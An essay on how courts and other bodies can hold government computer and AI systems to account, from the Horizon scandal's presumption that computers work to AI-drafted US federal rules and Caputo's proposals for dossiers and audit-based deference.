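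Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Since then, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The presumption is useful because without it, every case involving a bank statement or a telephone bill might need an expert witness. But it assumes that the other side can find evidence of a fault if there is one. A subpostmaster accused of taking £20,000 saw only the figure on the screen. Fujitsu kept the log of known errors, and the Post Office told many defendants that nobody else was having problems.

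In 2019 Justice Fraser ruled for 555 subpostmasters in *Bates v Post Office*. He found that bugs in the Horizon accounting system had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Even in that case, the Post Office had resisted handing over Horizon's error log. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect required the accused to prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in May 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

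The same problem can arise in a benefits tribunal if the judge treats a risk score or a generated summary as reliable because an official relied on it. A fairer rule would let a court presume that a disputed output is reliable only after the authority has disclosed the system's known faults, recent changes and test results. Disclosure would take little work for a well-run system, and simple records that nobody disputes would still need no expert.

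### Rules that AI helped to write

When American courts review regulations, they similarly assume that officials did their work properly unless someone shows otherwise. This is called the presumption of regularity. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, accept public comments and explain its final choice. A court can still set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence.

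Agencies now use AI for much of this work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to classify each comment on a proposed rule as supportive, opposed or neutral, and the Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their tone (Lee, 2026, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*). The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts regulatory documents (*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, 2026).

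The Transportation Department plans to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) quotes meeting notes in which the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough." He expected Gemini to take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that officials hoped AI would do 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

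The public learns about these tools mainly from inventories, which do not connect them to particular rules. The Environmental Protection Agency's inventory for 2025 has 82 numbered items, but not all of them are public, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) presents the law professor Bridget Dooling's argument that challengers need to know which rules AI drafted but cannot find out, because agencies do not acknowledge its use in specific rulemakings and readers cannot reliably recognise AI-generated text. Dooling thinks the presumption of regularity was tolerable when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules, but that AI has removed the basis for that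 assumption.

Others doubt that courts need to know whether an agency used AI. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, point out that the Act does not forbid agencies to use it. If an agency bases a rule on evidence, answers the significant comments and explains its reasoning coherently, a court will probably not ask how it wrote the rule. If the agency fails in these respects, the court will strike the rule down whether a person or an AI wrote it. They expect AI to matter mostly when a judge is already suspicious. An agency that picks one of three standards proposed by a model, after comparing their advantages, is in a stronger legal position than one that adopts the only standard the model offered.

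Their approach works reasonably well for public comments. A hospital that pointed out an error in an agency's cost estimate can read the final rule and see whether the agency answered. If the tool counted the hospital as a supporter and nobody read further, the hospital can see that its point went unanswered, and the court can act on the omission. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* covers a July 2026 panel at which the civil-rights lawyer Jonathan Walter warned that officials could tell a tool to discard every comment that mentions race or gender. People whose comments raised a serious point could likewise see that the agency hadn't answered them, but a court might never learn of the instruction.

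The approach works less well for drafting, because a language model can produce a coherent explanation for almost any choice. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute told the same panel that a court looks for a rational connection between evidence, reasoning and decision, but may be unable to tell whether the agency actually followed that reasoning. An agency could adopt a rule for one reason and have the model write 200 pages defending it on other grounds. Human lawyers can do this too, but they take longer and some might object.

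Evidence of how staff used an AI tool would help a court determine whether they or the tool made the choices. In 2025, SweetREX, a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency, reviewed more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. According to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, employees had to explain in writing why they disagreed with its recommendations, but did not have to explain why they agreed. A judge could reasonably treat that requirement as a sign that the tool was making the choices.

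Notice & Comment also describes an obstacle in the government's contracts. Agencies buy most AI through FAR Part 12, a fast procedure for commercial products that gives them largely the same terms as other customers. Those terms seldom include access to training data or audit logs, so the agency itself may have nothing to show a court. A slower procedure, FAR Part 15, would let it negotiate for that access.

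Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests using the comment period to ask an agency which AI product it used, what prompts staff entered, what the product returned and how staff checked it. Courts have long required agencies to disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule and the assumptions in any computer model they rely on. Ascher concedes that the Administrative Procedure Act may not require answers about every use, but the agency probably has to give a reasoned response to the legal arguments for disclosure. A refusal would be part of the record that the court reviews.

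### Caputo's three proposals

Caputo would change administrative law so that challengers do not have to extract this information case by case.

The first proposal is what Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier, a file on each AI system that an agency relies on in rulemaking or individual decisions. It would record the system's purpose, data, test results for different groups, known weaknesses, changes and supplier restrictions, and name the officials responsible. It would also state whether the people who review the system's outputs actually use their freedom to disagree. The file would be part of the official record of each decision, so a claimant could challenge the decision by showing, for example, that the agency never fixed a fault it knew about. High-stakes systems would need more documentation than a program that sorts mail.

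The second would require new procedure when an update materially changes how a system behaves. Caputo would look at the update's effects on outcomes, on the factors that drive them and on particular groups, as well as at changes to the system's basic design. Effects on groups need separate attention because totals can hide them. Suppose an agency receives 9,000 claims for physical conditions and 1,000 for mental illness, and approves 60 per cent of each. After an update, it approves 62 per cent of the claims for physical conditions and 42 per cent of those for mental illness. The total approved is still 6,000, but 180 more people with mental illness are refused.

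After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects. If the change altered the legal standard in practice, the agency would have to follow the full procedure for amending a rule. Caputo does not specify where the line between these two cases falls, and agencies would have an incentive to classify changes under the lighter duty.

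Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested, documented and monitored the system and an independent auditor had confirmed this. Without such an audit, the court would review the decision more sceptically. Judges would need to determine only whether competent people had examined the model, without having to understand it themselves. Internal audit units, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and a central reviewer for the systems with the greatest impact would share the auditing.

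The most serious objection is that an audit measures a system's average performance, while a claimant is entitled to a correct decision in her own case. If an independent audit finds that 98 per cent of a system's 50,000 refusals are right, 1,000 people have still been wrongly refused a benefit, and the audit does not help them. It could harm them if a judge reasons that a system with such a good record was probably right this time too. The courts in the Horizon cases reasoned in much this way, though they had no audit. Abiri makes a related point, that people judge an authority's legitimacy by whether it followed rules they recognise, gave reasons they can follow and offered a way to object, none of which accuracy guarantees.

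Caputo would keep individual appeals. The presumption would cover only the technical components, and a challenger could rebut it by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias the audit had missed. Caputo also wants agencies to give claimants individual explanations and help with appeals.

Deferring to an audit is adequate only if courts keep two questions apart. The first is whether the agency acted reasonably in using the tool at all, and a good audit is strong evidence on that. The second is whether a particular claimant qualifies for the benefit, which the tribunal should decide on the claimant's evidence, without presuming that the tool's output is correct. With that limit, deference to audits would improve on the present position, in which courts often defer to agencies that have tested nothing.

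Agencies might also satisfy the new rules only on paper. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. Caputo, introducing that reply, calls this danger "scrutability theater" and agrees that agencies need the right incentives. Caputo adds that the scheme works only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, the dossier will just add paperwork.

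### What a court can order

A claimant who wins an appeal usually gets only her own decision corrected. The authority can keep using the system for everyone else, as the Australian government did with Robodebt after losing at the tribunal.

A court that reviews the whole system has a harder choice. It can set aside every decision the system influenced, but this may leave millions of people waiting, including many whom the fault did not affect. It can instead leave the decisions in force while the authority repairs the process, but then people continue to go without money they are owed. Caputo suggests that sending the matter back may be enough for a procedural defect, but that a court may have to set the decisions aside if the system systematically refused eligible people.

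Between these extremes, a judge can order the authority to stop using one faulty input, to commission an outside audit or to reassess only the affected group. If the supplier claims trade secrecy, the court can let the claimant's expert examine the system under a duty of confidence. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights.

### Courts, ombudsmen, auditors and legislatures

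Courts are not always the best place to start. Powers differ from country to country, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Body | Access to the system | Expertise | Speed | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court or tribunal | What the parties produce or the judge orders them to disclose | Law; needs experts on software | Months to years | Can order disclosure and overturn decisions |
| Ombudsman | Can usually demand files after a complaint | Administrative practice | Often months | Usually only recommends a remedy |
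| Audit office | Can examine whole systems and many authorities | Data, testing and finance | Often a year or more per audit | Can demand records but not change decisions |
| Legislature | Can summon ministers and papers | Politics; few technical staff | Slow, unless there is a scandal | Can change the law, the budget or thousands of decisions at once |

A person who has lost a benefit and has a right of appeal should normally appeal first, since only the tribunal can order payment and the deadline is short. An ombudsman suits someone who cannot afford a lawyer or whose complaint is about delay or missing explanations. But an ombudsman depends on honest answers from officials, and Australian officials misled their ombudsman about Robodebt.

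Audit offices are best placed to find faults that no single claimant could prove. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed basic requirements, such as controls against bias or unauthorised access. It could act without a complaint and inspect working systems that the government would probably have resisted disclosing in court. Its report did not change the decision in any citizen's case, but a claimant could use findings like these in court to rebut the presumption that a system works.

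Legislatures have the broadest powers to challenge a decision but the least time to use them. Caputo describes members of Congress as having small staffs, dividing their attention across hundreds of subjects, and relying on records that the agencies control. AI could help them examine those records, for instance by showing how an agency's conclusion would change under a different assumption about costs, but it could not make them willing to look. The British Parliament acted on Horizon more than four years after the High Court had exposed the bugs, and only months after a television drama had made the scandal hard to ignore.

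A legislature can also act against the challenger, as Peter Marano found when Parliament validated HMRC's automated notices retrospectively.
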